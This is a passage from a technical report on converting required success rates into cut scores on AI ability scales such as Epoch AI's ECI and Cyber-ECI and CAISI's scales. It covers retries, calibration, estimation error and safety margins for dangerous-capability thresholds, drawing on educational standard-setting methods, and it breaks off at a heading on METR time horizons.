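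Before fitting ECI, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, according to its *Included benchmarks*. A raw requirement of 50% on four-option questions then becomes 33%, because 50% is a third of the way from 25% to 100%. Converting the 33% with the ordinary formula again gives a cut score 4.6 points below the difficulty. Converting the raw 50% with a rescaled difficulty would set the cut score 4.6 points too high, and the error would not be visible in the result.

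Errors in the answer key put a ceiling on the success rate. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, and rescales scores so that the highest possible score counts as one. If a perfect model could score only 57%, a raw score of 50% is 88% of the maximum. At a slope of 0.15, that corresponds to an ability 13 points above the difficulty. A threshold that required a raw score of 80% would never trigger, however capable models became. A broken grading script or a missing tool would also create a ceiling, so evaluators need to check that somebody can complete every task before they set the required success rate. With both a floor *c* and a ceiling *d*, the fraction inside the logarithm becomes (p − c) / (d − p).

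A required success rate of exactly 0% or 100% can't be converted, because the formula returns minus or plus infinity. Epoch AI's fit avoids this problem for observed scores by treating anything below 0.1% as 0.1% and anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. This works for fitting because a model's other scores also help determine its ability. Using the same rule to convert a 100% requirement into a cut score would give 231.7 on WeirdML and 178.3 on ARC-AGI, but both numbers would mostly reflect the choice of 99.9%.

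Epoch AI also takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across reasoning settings and providers. Cut scores based on ECI's difficulties and slopes therefore apply to a model at its best setting. A developer that runs a new model only once, at its default setting, would place it too low relative to these cut scores.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can often try again, so a threshold may count a model as capable if it succeeds at least once in several attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − q)^k. A 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts therefore requires a 6.7% chance per attempt, as in the simulated network attack. The log-odds are ln(0.067/0.933) = −2.634, so with a slope of 0.15 the cut score is 17.6 points below the difficulty.

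| Attempts allowed | Chance needed on each attempt | Cut score relative to the difficulty, slope 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | −5.9 |
| 5 | 13% | −12.7 |
| 10 | 6.7% | −17.6 |
| 50 | 1.4% | −28.5 |
| 100 | 0.7% | −33.1 |

Beyond about ten attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts lowers the required ability by roughly another 15 points (ln 10 / 0.15). At WeirdML's shallower slope of 0.08, ten attempts would lower it by 33 points.

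These figures overstate how much retrying helps. A model that misunderstands a task, or lacks knowledge the task requires, will probably fail every time for the same reason. The logistic curve gives the average chance of success for models of a given ability on tasks of a given difficulty, and the chance for one model on one task may be far from that average. Suppose a model's average success rate is 6.7% on a large set of tasks. If it has a 6.7% chance on every task, ten attempts at each will solve half the set. If it has a two-thirds chance on a tenth of the tasks and no chance on the rest, ten attempts at each will solve 10% of the set, and a thousand attempts will not solve any more.

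*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern when small language models attempted 128 competition mathematics problems many times. The failure rate on any single problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate across all problems fell only as a power law, which is much slower. Single-attempt success rates varied widely, and after many attempts the remaining failures came mostly from a long tail of problems that the models almost never solved. Evaluators can therefore apply the formula to a success rate they have measured for the model on a specific task, but not to one read off the ability scale.

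Attempts can also affect each other directly. An agent that keeps notes can learn from its failures and become more likely to succeed on later attempts. In a real attack, a failed attempt may alert the defenders or use up materials, which lowers the chance of success on the next one. Evaluators can avoid most of these assumptions by calibrating on the outcome they care about. If the threshold allows ten attempts, they can give every model in the calibration ten attempts, record whether any succeeded, and estimate a difficulty for the ten-attempt version of the task. The ability value for a 50% requirement is then equal to that difficulty, and no formula for retries is needed.

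### Cut scores in educational testing

Testing bodies have converted descriptions of competence into points on a scale for decades, a process they call standard setting. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text from NCME, a US association of educational testers, describes it as finding a point on a score scale that divides test-takers into groups, such as pass and fail. The statistical model converts experts' judgement into a number.

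In the Angoff method, each judge imagines a person who is only just competent and estimates, question by question, the chance that this person answers correctly. The estimates add up to a cut score in raw marks. *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* describes the Angoff method as the most widely applied and easy to explain. When the questions have known difficulties and slopes, testers can use the test characteristic curve to convert the cut score to an ability.

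Experts on dangerous capabilities could do the same for a model that only just reaches a threshold. Suppose they estimate success rates of 85%, 75%, 70%, 50% and 20% for the five tasks above. The average is 60%, so the cut score is 154.8. Their estimates also roughly match the rates that the curves predict at that ability (90%, 79%, 67%, 46% and 18%). A judge who estimated 60% for every task would get the same cut score, but no model on this scale would have those success rates, because the tasks differ too much in difficulty. Comparing each judge's estimates with the curves reveals this kind of error, which the average hides.

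Lin (2006), in *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards*, explains that testers developed the bookmark method to address perceived problems with the Angoff method. Judges get a booklet of questions in order of difficulty instead of estimating percentages. They place a bookmark between the last question a borderline test-taker would probably get right and the first they would probably get wrong. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* describes a typical procedure, in which small groups, usually of six to eight people, discuss what each question requires before each judge places a bookmark.

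Testers put a number on "probably" and call it the response probability. Two-thirds is a common choice. Suppose judges expect a borderline dangerous model to do the first four of our five tasks but not the fifth. They place the bookmark after the fourth task, which has difficulty 156. With a response probability of two-thirds, the cut score is 156 + ln(2)/0.15 = 160.6. With a response probability of 50% it is 156, and with 80% it is 165.2. The judges' opinion is the same in all three cases, but the choice of response probability moves the cut score by up to nine points.

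PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, divides ability into bands called proficiency levels. According to the OECD's *PISA 2012 Technical Report* (2014), a student at the bottom of a level should get at least half the questions right on a test whose questions are spread evenly across that level. PISA meets this condition with levels about 0.8 wide on the raw logistic scale, where the slope is 1, and a response probability of 62%. A student at the bottom of a level has a 62% chance on its easiest questions and a 42% chance on its hardest, for an average of about 52%. A student at the top averages about 70%.

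In a level of width x, the average question is x/2 harder than the easiest ones, so a student needs an ability at least x/2 above the easiest questions to have an even chance on the average one. By the conversion formula, the response probability must therefore be at least exp(x/2) / (1 + exp(x/2)). This minimum is 60% for a width of 0.8, and a response probability of 62% is enough for widths up to about 0.97.

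Threshold tasks could use the same construction. An evaluator would define a band of difficulty that covers the dangerous work and require an average success rate of at least 50% on tasks spread across it. The band would keep the same meaning even if every task in it changed.

### The dispute over response probability

The OECD calls the choice of response probability, the chance of success that counts as enough, "essentially arbitrary". Levels on the PISA mathematics scale are 62.3 points wide. If that width equals 0.8 on the raw scale, raising the response probability from 50% to 62% shifts a question's position by about 38 points, more than half a level. The OECD uses both numbers, defining a question's difficulty at 50% but often reporting it at 62% when it describes mastery. *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that around three-quarters of students in OECD countries reached at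 least the baseline level in science. That share could have been quite different with another response probability, even if every student had given the same answers.

Kolstad (2018), in *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping*, traces how American testers chose the required success rate. When they first put the national school assessment's reading questions on a scale in the 1980s, they used 80%, which an earlier paper had called the "mastery threshold". In mathematics, this left too few example questions at the top of the scale, so they used 65%, midway between 80% and 50%. The assessment's governing board also tried 65%, but found few questions at its Advanced level and lowered the rate to 50% to get more examples.

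Statisticians then offered a reason for two-thirds, but *Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67* (Baldwin, 2018) shows that it is mistaken. In the relevant model, a correct answer and an incorrect answer carry the same information about ability. That information is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, and is largest at 50%. The argument for two-thirds multiplies it by p again to get p² × (1 − p), which is largest at 67%. Supporters of the bookmark method took this to mean that a correct answer is most informative at 67%.

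High response probabilities can also lead readers to underestimate what people can do. Kolstad illustrates this with the 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey, which reported results at a response probability of 80%. Nearly half of adults answered one of its questions correctly, but only a quarter scored high enough to count as having mastered it. For another question, about an appliance repair, 72% answered correctly and 52% reached its level. The *New York Times* printed this question among its examples and reported that about half of those tested could not answer a harder one. According to Kolstad, the reporter had confused scoring too low for an 80% chance of success with being unable to answer. He also notes that raising the response probability has the same effect as lowering everyone's ability. He calculates that going from 50% to 65% on one of the survey's scales was equivalent to taking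 17 to 20 points off every adult's score, when the survey's reporting levels were 50 points wide.

His objection to treating shallow questions more strictly also applies to benchmarks. In one of his examples, the cut scores for two questions are 30 points apart at a required success rate of 50% and 53 points apart at 65%, because the harder question also has a shallower slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI similarly go from identical cut scores to a 10.7-point gap. A shallow slope means success depends less on the ability being measured, so the tasks with the weakest connection to the scale get the highest cut scores.

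Defenders of the bookmark method could answer that the choice of success rate doesn't matter if judges take it into account. A judge with a fixed idea of the borderline test-taker would place the bookmark earlier under an 80% rule than under a 50% rule, and the cut score would stay the same. In our five-task set, such a judge might place the bookmark after the task at 156 under the 80% rule (cut score 165.2) and after the task at 165 under the 50% rule (cut score 165).

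The National Academies' *July 2004 Bookmark Standard-Setting Session with the 1992 NALS Data* describes a test of this using questions from the adult literacy survey. The organisers seated 42 adult-education specialists at nine tables and assigned three tables to each required success rate, or response probability, of 50%, 67% and 80%. Judges at 80% placed their bookmarks only about two questions earlier than judges at 50%, and even this difference was of borderline statistical significance. The resulting cut scores rose by 1.33 points for each percentage point of response probability, or about 40 points between 50% and 80%. Of the 37 judges who answered a follow-up question, 27 described the correct direction of adjustment, but the judges adjusted far too little. The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) reports that the committee behind the experiment then told all the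 judges at its next session to use 67%. This made the judges comparable with each other but left the choice of 67% unexplained.

This was a small experiment about literacy, and virologists or security specialists might not do as badly. But their task would be harder, because they would have to imagine a borderline dangerous AI model, which few of them have seen. A developer could check for this problem by asking the same panel to place bookmarks at success rates of both 50% and 80%. Any difference between the two cut scores would measure how much the result depends on the instructions.

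### Choosing between 50% and 80%

Kolstad prefers 50% unless the use of the results gives a reason to choose another rate. For capability thresholds, 50% is practical because the cut score equals the task difficulty, so errors in the slope don't affect it. Tasks also give the most information about models near the cut score. At 80%, p × (1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which makes the standard error of the ability estimate 25% larger for the same number of tasks.

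The argument for 80% is that a model that fails half the time is hard to describe as able to do the job. This makes sense for work in which failures do serious damage and nobody is checking, such as running a research project unattended. It makes much less sense for misuse, where an attacker can discard the failures. For misuse, the choice depends on how bad an unguarded success is compared with needless safeguards. Suppose that safeguards are worthwhile when the chance of success times the harm of an unguarded success exceeds the chance of failure times the burden of needless safeguards. If the harm is four times the burden, the break-even chance of success is 20%, which puts the cut score 9.2 points below the difficulty at a slope of 0.15. Waiting for 80% would be right only if needless safeguards were four times as bad as an unguarded success, which few people would accept for a biological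 weapon.

The structure of the dangerous work can also determine the required rate. If an attack consists of ten equally difficult steps and one failure ends it, an even chance of completing it requires a 93% success rate on each step, which puts the cut score 17.6 points above the difficulty of a step. If the attacker can attempt the whole chain ten times, an even chance of at least one success requires only a 6.7% chance per attempt, which corresponds to 76% per step and a cut score 7.8 points above the difficulty of a step. These cut scores are rough because they again assume independence. However, a developer that writes down the number of steps, the number of attempts and how serious each of the two mistakes would be can defend its 76% or 20%. Others can then dispute those inputs, which they can't do if the developer picks 50% or 80% without giving reasons.

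## Estimating how hard the threshold tasks are

To convert a required success rate into a cut score, evaluators need the difficulty and slope of the threshold tasks on the common scale. They estimate both from the results of models that attempted the tasks. To place the tasks on a general scale such as ECI, they need models that have also taken the general benchmarks. They can then either fit all the results together or keep the general scale fixed and estimate only the threshold tasks' difficulty and slope.

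### Joint and fixed-scale calibration

Joint calibration puts all scores on the threshold tasks and general benchmarks into one table and estimates every ability, difficulty and slope at once. Epoch AI fits ECI this way, so an evaluator could add the threshold tasks as another benchmark and rerun the fit. Each model's estimated ability would then depend partly on its threshold-task scores, and uncertainty about abilities would carry over into the difficulty estimates.

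The drawback is that the general scale moves whenever the set of tasks changes. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted their model 100 times, the frontier's estimated yearly gain had a median of 0.54 raw units, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64.

Fixed-scale calibration takes the models' abilities as given and estimates only the difficulty and slope of the new tasks. Taking the log-odds of both sides of the logistic formula gives ln(score / (1 − score)) = slope × (ability − difficulty), which is a straight line in ability. Take four invented models that have attempted the same set of threshold tasks:

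| Ability | Score on the threshold tasks | Log-odds of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 10% | −2.20 |
| 142 | 25% | −1.10 |
| 149 | 50% | 0 |
| 156 | 70% | 0.85 |

The best straight line through these points gives the set a slope of about 0.146 per point of ability and a difficulty of about 149.7, the ability at which the line crosses zero. In practice evaluators would use logistic regression, which gives more weight to scores near 50%, but the estimates here would be almost the same.

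This method doesn't change the general scale, and outsiders can repeat it in a spreadsheet. However, it ignores the error in the ability estimates, so it understates the uncertainty in the result. This error also tends to flatten the fitted slope. If the models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 8 points and each estimate has a standard error of 2, the slope is roughly 6% too shallow, which raises an 80% cut score by about half a point.

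Once the difficulties of the threshold tasks have been estimated, very few answers can be enough to place a new model on the scale. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 65 models to each of 109,564 questions. They fitted the question parameters on 55 of the models, then held them fixed and estimated the abilities of the other ten from a few answers each. With 16 well-chosen questions per model, they predicted scores on 112 unseen sets of tasks with an average error of under 7 percentage points. They estimated several abilities for each model, which worked better than estimating one.

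### Which models the calibration needs

Models with about a 50% chance of solving a task contribute the most to the estimate of its difficulty. If p is a model's chance of success, its answer provides information about difficulty in proportion to p × (1 − p), just as it does for ability, because the logistic formula depends only on the difference between the two. That value is 0.25 for a model at 50% and 0.0196 for a model at 2%, so it would take about 13 models at 2% to provide as much information as one model at 50%.

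One model with a middling score still isn't enough, because many pairs of slope and difficulty fit a single score. Estimating the slope requires models of different abilities, preferably some scoring well below 50% and some well above. If the set in the example above has 20 equally hard tasks and each model attempts each task once, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.9 points in the difficulty and 0.04 in the slope. With four weaker models at 125, 130, 135 and 140, whose expected scores run from 2% to 18%, the standard error in the difficulty rises to roughly 8.5 points and the error in the slope more than doubles.

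Developers usually run their dangerous-capability tests on new models, so they have few results at other ability levels. They could also test older and smaller models, but would have to use the same prompts, tools and budgets. Truong, Tu and colleagues (*Item Response Scaling Laws*, 2026) warn that difficulties estimated in one setup may not transfer to another.

The same paper used simulated test-takers and 100 simulated questions to test how many models a calibration needs. When all questions shared one slope, a fit to pass/fail answers needed at least 64 test-takers to recover the difficulties well, while two were enough for a fit to success rates. When slopes differed between questions, the pass/fail fit needed 128 test-takers to come close to the success-rate fit. But the simulation gave each success rate an error of only one percentage point. A real model with a success rate near 50%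 would need about 2,500 attempts per question to match that, and after ten attempts the error is 16 points. Even ten attempts at a long cyber operation are expensive, so the result for two test-takers doesn't apply to most threshold tasks.

Task difficulty is also harder to estimate with real sets of models because their abilities cluster. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions modelled on six widely used benchmarks and compared four estimation tools. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable task parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions apply to an evaluator who has a dozen frontier models and a handful of old ones.

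The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends standard item response models when the table of results is complete, and a method that accounts for why results are missing when it is sparse. In cyber and biology testing, results are often missing for a reason related to the score. For instance, evaluators stop running a test once models saturate it, and developers choose which results to publish.

### How Epoch AI built its cyber scale

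Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) introduced the Cyber-ECI, a scale that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, to compare Claude Mythos Preview with the trend in earlier models. The benchmarks mostly test how well a model can exploit known software weaknesses. The data come from leaderboards, system cards, papers and, in several cases, values Epoch AI read off published charts.

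The benchmarks use very different scoring rules. Several are capture-the-flag suites, sets of security puzzles where the solver breaks into a test system to retrieve a hidden string.

| Benchmark | What the score records | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag suites of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Share of puzzles solved, at each of four levels | 1 |
| UK AISI's simulated networks | Average share of the attack steps completed | 1 |
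| CyberGym | Share of 1,507 known vulnerabilities for which the model causes a crash | 1 |
| ExploitGym | Share of 898 known vulnerabilities the model exploits fully | 1 |
| ExploitBench | Average share of 16 capabilities reached, over 41 vulnerabilities | 1 |
| Anthropic's SCONE-Bench | Share of 405 blockchain contracts exploited | 8 |
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag suite | Share of hard puzzles solved | 12, from 16 runs |
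| OpenAI's simulated networks | Share of 15 networks completed | 16 |

Epoch AI gives each benchmark its own difficulty under its own scoring rule, without converting repeated attempts into single ones. The difficulty of SCONE-Bench is therefore the ability at which a model exploits half of the contracts given eight attempts at each. This works as long as every model gets the same number of attempts, but a threshold that allows only one attempt can't use the same difficulty. If attempts were independent and the slope were 0.15, the single-attempt difficulty would be about 16 points higher.

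OpenAI's system cards describe 16 runs per puzzle, with the result taken over the best set of 12, so a model may get 16 attempts instead of 12. If the best 12 include any successful run, one success in 16 is enough to pass. For a puzzle that a model solves on 5% of attempts, this raises the chance of a pass from 46% to 56%.

As with FrontierMath, Epoch AI rescales scores on benchmarks that contain impossible tasks. It found that about 5% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities are described too vaguely, so it counts a score of 95% as full marks. It suspects that the highest achievable score is even lower and that the best models have essentially saturated the benchmark. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow a full exploit, and Epoch AI counts 65% as full marks. A model that exploits 200 of the 898 vulnerabilities therefore scores 34% rather than 22%.

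Epoch AI reports that any ExploitGym cap of 50% or more gives similar results. This is plausible for the ability estimates, because a cap rescales every model's score on the benchmark in the same way and the fitted difficulty absorbs most of the change. A cut score is more sensitive to the cap. Exploiting half of the achievable vulnerabilities means exploiting 269 with a cap of 60%, 292 with 65%, 314 with 70%, and 449 if evaluators forget the cap. A threshold on such a benchmark should therefore include the number of tasks as well as the percentage.

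Epoch AI also entered UK AISI's four puzzle levels as four separate benchmarks, which gives them more influence than one combined score would have. On the simulated networks, it used only runs with a budget of 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, which had a lower limit but stopped improving well before reaching it. Mythos Preview fully completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it in any. Epoch AI had to leave out this informative result because the benchmark records the average number of steps, which UK AISI did not report for Mythos Preview.

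Cyber-ECI is a separate cyber scale, although its unit comes from a fit that includes general benchmarks. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI usually keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates only the models' abilities from the domain's benchmarks. For Cyber-ECI, it starts from a new joint fit of general and cyber benchmarks instead of the published ECI. A model's ECI and Cyber-ECI values can therefore differ, and a cut score computed from benchmark parameters in the cyber fit should be compared only with Cyber-ECI values.

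Epoch AI also warns that domain values made this way cannot show long-term trends within a domain, probably because the joint fit gives each model a single ability and adjusts the domain's difficulties and slopes to match. If models improved unusually fast at cyber tasks, the fit would give the cyber benchmarks steeper slopes, and the cyber values would still rise at about the same pace as general ability.

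### One scale for single tasks

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fits its scale to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, CAISI (2026) used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks in cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In the fit, CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally.

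CAISI chose the simplest logistic model, in which every task has the same slope, for its simplicity and strong predictions. It presents abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where 200 extra points multiply the odds of solving any task by about 3. A later CAISI report describes the same scale as 400 points for a tenfold change in the odds, which agrees because multiplying by 3.16 twice gives about 10.

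| Model | CAISI ability, with 95% interval | Expected success on a task of difficulty 1000 | Actual score on CAISI's cyber benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 82% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 50% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 24% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 19% | 32% |

The cyber scores, on 285 capture-the-flag puzzles, are closer together than they would be if every puzzle had a difficulty of 1000. A spread in puzzle difficulty would explain this, as would a cyber ability that differs from the overall one. Cyber tasks make up only a fifth of the weight, so the overall ability mostly reflects other work. DeepSeek's 32% is an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on a subset of the puzzles and used the fitted difficulties to predict its score on the full set.

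With equal slopes, the distance between a task's difficulty and its cut score is the same for every task: 241 points for a required success rate of 80% and 512 for 95%. The stated error of the cut score doesn't include any error in the slope. If a task's true slope is half the slope used in the fit, its 80% cut score is 482 points above its difficulty, and the error bars won't show the mistake. Evaluators who use equal slopes should check whether the curve also fits the results of models whose ability is far from the task's difficulty, or require a 50% success rate, at which the cut score equals the difficulty whatever the slope.

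CAISI later split the scale. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) uses one fit for overall capabilities, with 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and another for cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on the overall scale and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the cyber scale. The cyber fit includes two current benchmarks, ExploitBench and the puzzles, and two older ones, Cybench and CVE-Bench. Keeping old benchmarks in the fit helps connect old models to new ones, even after the best models have saturated those benchmarks.

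The two current benchmarks rank the strongest models differently. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and 66% on the puzzles, while GPT-5.5 scored 41% and 71%. A single estimate of cyber ability has to combine these results, so which model comes out ahead depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. CAISI switched off both models' system-level safeguards for these runs because refusals would have made the models look less capable.

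A model's ability estimate is less certain when the model has attempted few tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on which the two institutes could run only some of their tests. They estimated Kimi K3's cyber ability from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench alone, so its interval is wider than those of other models. The estimate also reflects only exploit development, which is one part of what the scale covers for other models.

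### Tasks that almost no model solves

The hardest threshold tasks are often the most relevant to the danger, but their difficulty is also the hardest to estimate. Suppose three models with abilities of 140, 145 and 150 all fail a task with a slope of 0.15. If the task's difficulty were 160, the probability that all three fail would be 70%. At a difficulty of 170 it would be 92%, and at 200 it would be 99.9%. Raising the difficulty always makes the failures more probable, so no finite difficulty fits the results best.

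Fitting software still gives a difficulty estimate because the fit doesn't rely on the data alone. Ho and colleagues add a small penalty on large parameter values. Epoch AI's current method confines each difficulty to a wide range in advance and treats a score of zero as 0.1%. If a model at 150 scores 0.1%, the implied difficulty is 196 with a slope of 0.15 and 236 with a slope of 0.08. Both values mostly reflect the choice of 0.1%.

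A few successes aren't enough to determine a task's difficulty. If a model with ability 150 succeeds 2% of the time, the data determine only that the slope multiplied by the gap between the task's difficulty and the model's ability is 3.89. The difficulty is then 163 if the slope is 0.30, 176 if it is 0.15 and 189 if it is 0.10. Running the model thousands of times would measure the 2% precisely without narrowing this range, because estimating how quickly success rises with ability requires results from more capable models.

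Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of its newest benchmarks for this reason. Few models had done well on them, so most of the scores lay on the flat part of the curve, and the estimates had much larger errors than those for older benchmarks. The errors are mostly upward partly because chance affects the estimate unevenly. Suppose a model at 150 attempts a task 50 times with a true success rate of 2%. One success is expected, which gives a difficulty of 176 if the slope is 0.15. Three successes would lower the estimate to 168, but there is a 36% chance of no successes, which would make the estimate infinite.

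Overestimating a task's difficulty sets the cut score too high, so the safeguards come too late. This bias should shrink as models improve, which could lead a developer to lower the cut score just as its models approach it. Anyone who doesn't know about the bias could think the developer was changing the rules, so developers should state in their policies in advance that they will re-estimate the difficulties of new tasks.

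Truong and colleagues removed questions with extremely low success rates from their calibration because such questions can't separate the models. Evaluators of threshold tasks can't simply do the same, since the unsolved tasks may be the ones closest to a real attack. They can report a lower bound on the tasks' difficulty instead. The highest milestone on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks. If the tasks were equally hard, this result would rule out a success rate above about 7% with 95% confidence, which would put the milestone's difficulty at least 450 CAISI points above Kimi K3's ability.

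The strongest models in the same report reached the milestone on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Because this is about half, their results place the milestone's difficulty close to their own ability and give a usable estimate of it, whereas Kimi K3's results give only a bound. Evaluators may be able to calibrate a threshold task that today's models can't do as soon as the next generation of models arrives.

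Evaluators who can't wait can split the task into stages. ExploitBench awards credit for 16 capabilities, and UK AISI's simulated network counts 32 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of those steps, so its results are informative about the middle of the attack even though it completed the whole network only once in ten attempts. Stage results show which stage stops the models, and evaluators can watch that stage for progress. These results don't determine the difficulty of the complete task, because success on one step usually depends on completing earlier ones.

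### Error in the cut score

The cut score is b + L/a, where b is the difficulty, a is the slope and L is ln(p / (1 − p)) for the required success rate p. An error in the difficulty moves the cut score by the same amount. A small error in the slope moves it by L/a² times as much, in the opposite direction when p is above 50%. Squaring and combining the two effects gives the approximate variance:

Var(cut score) ≈ Var(b) + (L² / a⁴) × Var(a) − 2 × (L / a²) × Cov(a, b)

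The covariance, Cov(a, b), measures whether errors in the slope and the difficulty tend to go in the same direction. This example sets it to zero for now and uses a task with a difficulty of 150 (standard error 3) and a slope of 0.15 (standard error 0.03). For a required rate of 80%, L is 1.386 and L/a² is 61.6, so the slope contributes an error of 61.6 × 0.03 = 1.85 points. Adding the square of this, 3.4, to the difficulty's variance of 9 gives 12.4, and the total error is the square root, 3.5 points. For a required rate of 95%, the slope contributes 3.9 points and the total error is 4.9.

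A model at 162 on the same scale, with a standard error of 2, is 2.8 points past the 80% cut score of 159.2. The standard error of this gap combines the errors of both scores and is √(12.4 + 4) = 4.05 points. The gap is 0.68 times its standard error, so under a normal distribution the probability that the model is really past the cut score is 75%.

| Required success rate | Cut score | Error of the cut score | Probability that a model at 162 is past it |
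|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150.0 | 3.0 | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 159.2 | 3.5 | 75% |
| 95% | 169.6 | 4.9 | 8% |

A 95% interval around the 80% cut score, including the error in the model's estimated ability, extends 7.9 points either way. Evaluators could be confident that a model was below the threshold only if its estimated ability was under about 151, and that it was above the threshold only if the estimate exceeded 167. At its recent pace, the frontier needs more than a year to cover those 16 points. During that time, a developer that insisted on 95% confidence could neither rule out the capability nor conclude that its model had it.

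Leaving out the covariance between slope and difficulty makes the error look too small when most of the models are weaker than the task. Their scores determine the lower part of the curve, and evaluators have to extrapolate the rest. A shallower slope then goes with a higher difficulty, so the covariance is negative and increases the variance of the cut score for required rates above 50%. For the four weak models between 125 and 140, the error of the 80% cut score is 13.6 points with the covariance and 10.0 without it.

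With the same four models, the error for a required rate of 20% is 3.8 points. The 20% cut score is at about 141, close to the strongest of the models, while the 80% cut score is 19 points above it. Low required rates are therefore easier to calibrate when few models do well on the threshold tasks.

The variance formula assumes that errors are small, but a slope error of a fifth is large enough to make the uncertainty in the cut score lopsided. The 80% cut score rises by 2.3 points if the slope is 0.12, one standard error below the estimate, but falls by only 1.5 if the slope is 0.18, one standard error above. Epoch AI's method avoids the approximation because it produces thousands of plausible combinations of abilities, difficulties and slopes, usually 1,000 from each of four runs. An evaluator could compute the cut score in each of the 4,000 combinations and count how many put the model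 past it. If 3,000 did, the probability would be 75%. This would account for the covariance and for any link between the model's own ability and the difficulty of tasks it helped to calibrate.

The model's error depends on which benchmarks it was tested on. In a toy calculation, the forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a model scoring 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier, has an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75. A model scoring 95% would be at 176 ± 4, although the post warns that its assumption of constant noise works badly near 0% or 100%. If the model at 162 had an error of 4 instead of 2, the probability that it was past the 80% cut score would fall from 75% to 70%.

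### Safety margins and the cost of each mistake

A developer can make a mistake by releasing a model without the safeguards when it has crossed the threshold, or by applying them when it hasn't. A missed threshold gives attackers access to the capability, and for open-weight models the mistake is permanent, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Needless safeguards block legitimate biologists and security researchers and delay products, but a developer can remove them after further tests.

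The break-even rule for choosing a required success rate works here too. If a missed threshold is four times as bad as needless safeguards, the developer should apply safeguards once the probability of being past the cut score exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. With a combined error of 4.05 points, that probability reaches 20% when the model's estimated ability is 3.4 points below the cut score, so the safety margin is 3.4 points.

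| How much worse a missed threshold is | Probability at which to act | Ability at which to act, for a cut score of 159.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 159.2 |
| 4 times | 20% | 155.8 |
| 9 times | 10% | 154.0 |
| 19 times | 5% | 152.6 |

Even the largest margin in the table, 6.7 points, is less than six months of progress at the frontier. A developer that waited until it was 95% confident that the model had crossed the threshold would act at 165.9 instead. Waiting that long is right only if adding needless safeguards is 19 times as bad as missing the threshold.

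If a developer chose a required success rate of 20% because an unguarded success would be four times as bad as needless safeguards, it should average the model's chance of success over the uncertainty in the fit and act when the average reaches 20%. In the example, this happens less than one point below the 20% cut score of 140.8. Applying the full margin of 3.4 points would count the same harms twice. The full margin makes sense when the required rate comes from elsewhere, such as a regulation that makes safeguards mandatory at 80%.

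Better data can reduce the margin needed. Of the combined variance of 16.4 at the 80% cut score, 9 comes from uncertainty in the task's difficulty, 4 from the model's ability and 3.4 from the slope. Halving the error in the difficulty would cut the margin for a fourfold cost ratio from 3.4 points to 2.6. Testing more models of middling ability on the threshold tasks would reduce this error and also improve the estimate of the slope. Running the new model on more general benchmarks would reduce only the variance from its ability.

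The margin covers random error but not systematic bias. Overestimating a new task's difficulty sets the cut score too high, and weak elicitation makes the model's ability look too low, so both delay the safeguards. A developer that suspects either problem should correct the estimate before adding the margin, for example by using a lower bound for the difficulty or retesting the model with better tools and a larger budget.

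## Autonomy and cyber scales built on human working time

When evaluators estimate difficulty from model scores, a task that no model has solved gets no finite difficulty, but it does when they define difficulty as the time a skilled person needs. METR measures autonomous software work this way, and other groups have adopted the method for cyber operations. The method gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given chance of success. A threshold such as "a 40-hour horizon at 50%" is therefore already a point on an ability scale.

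### How METR measures a time horizon

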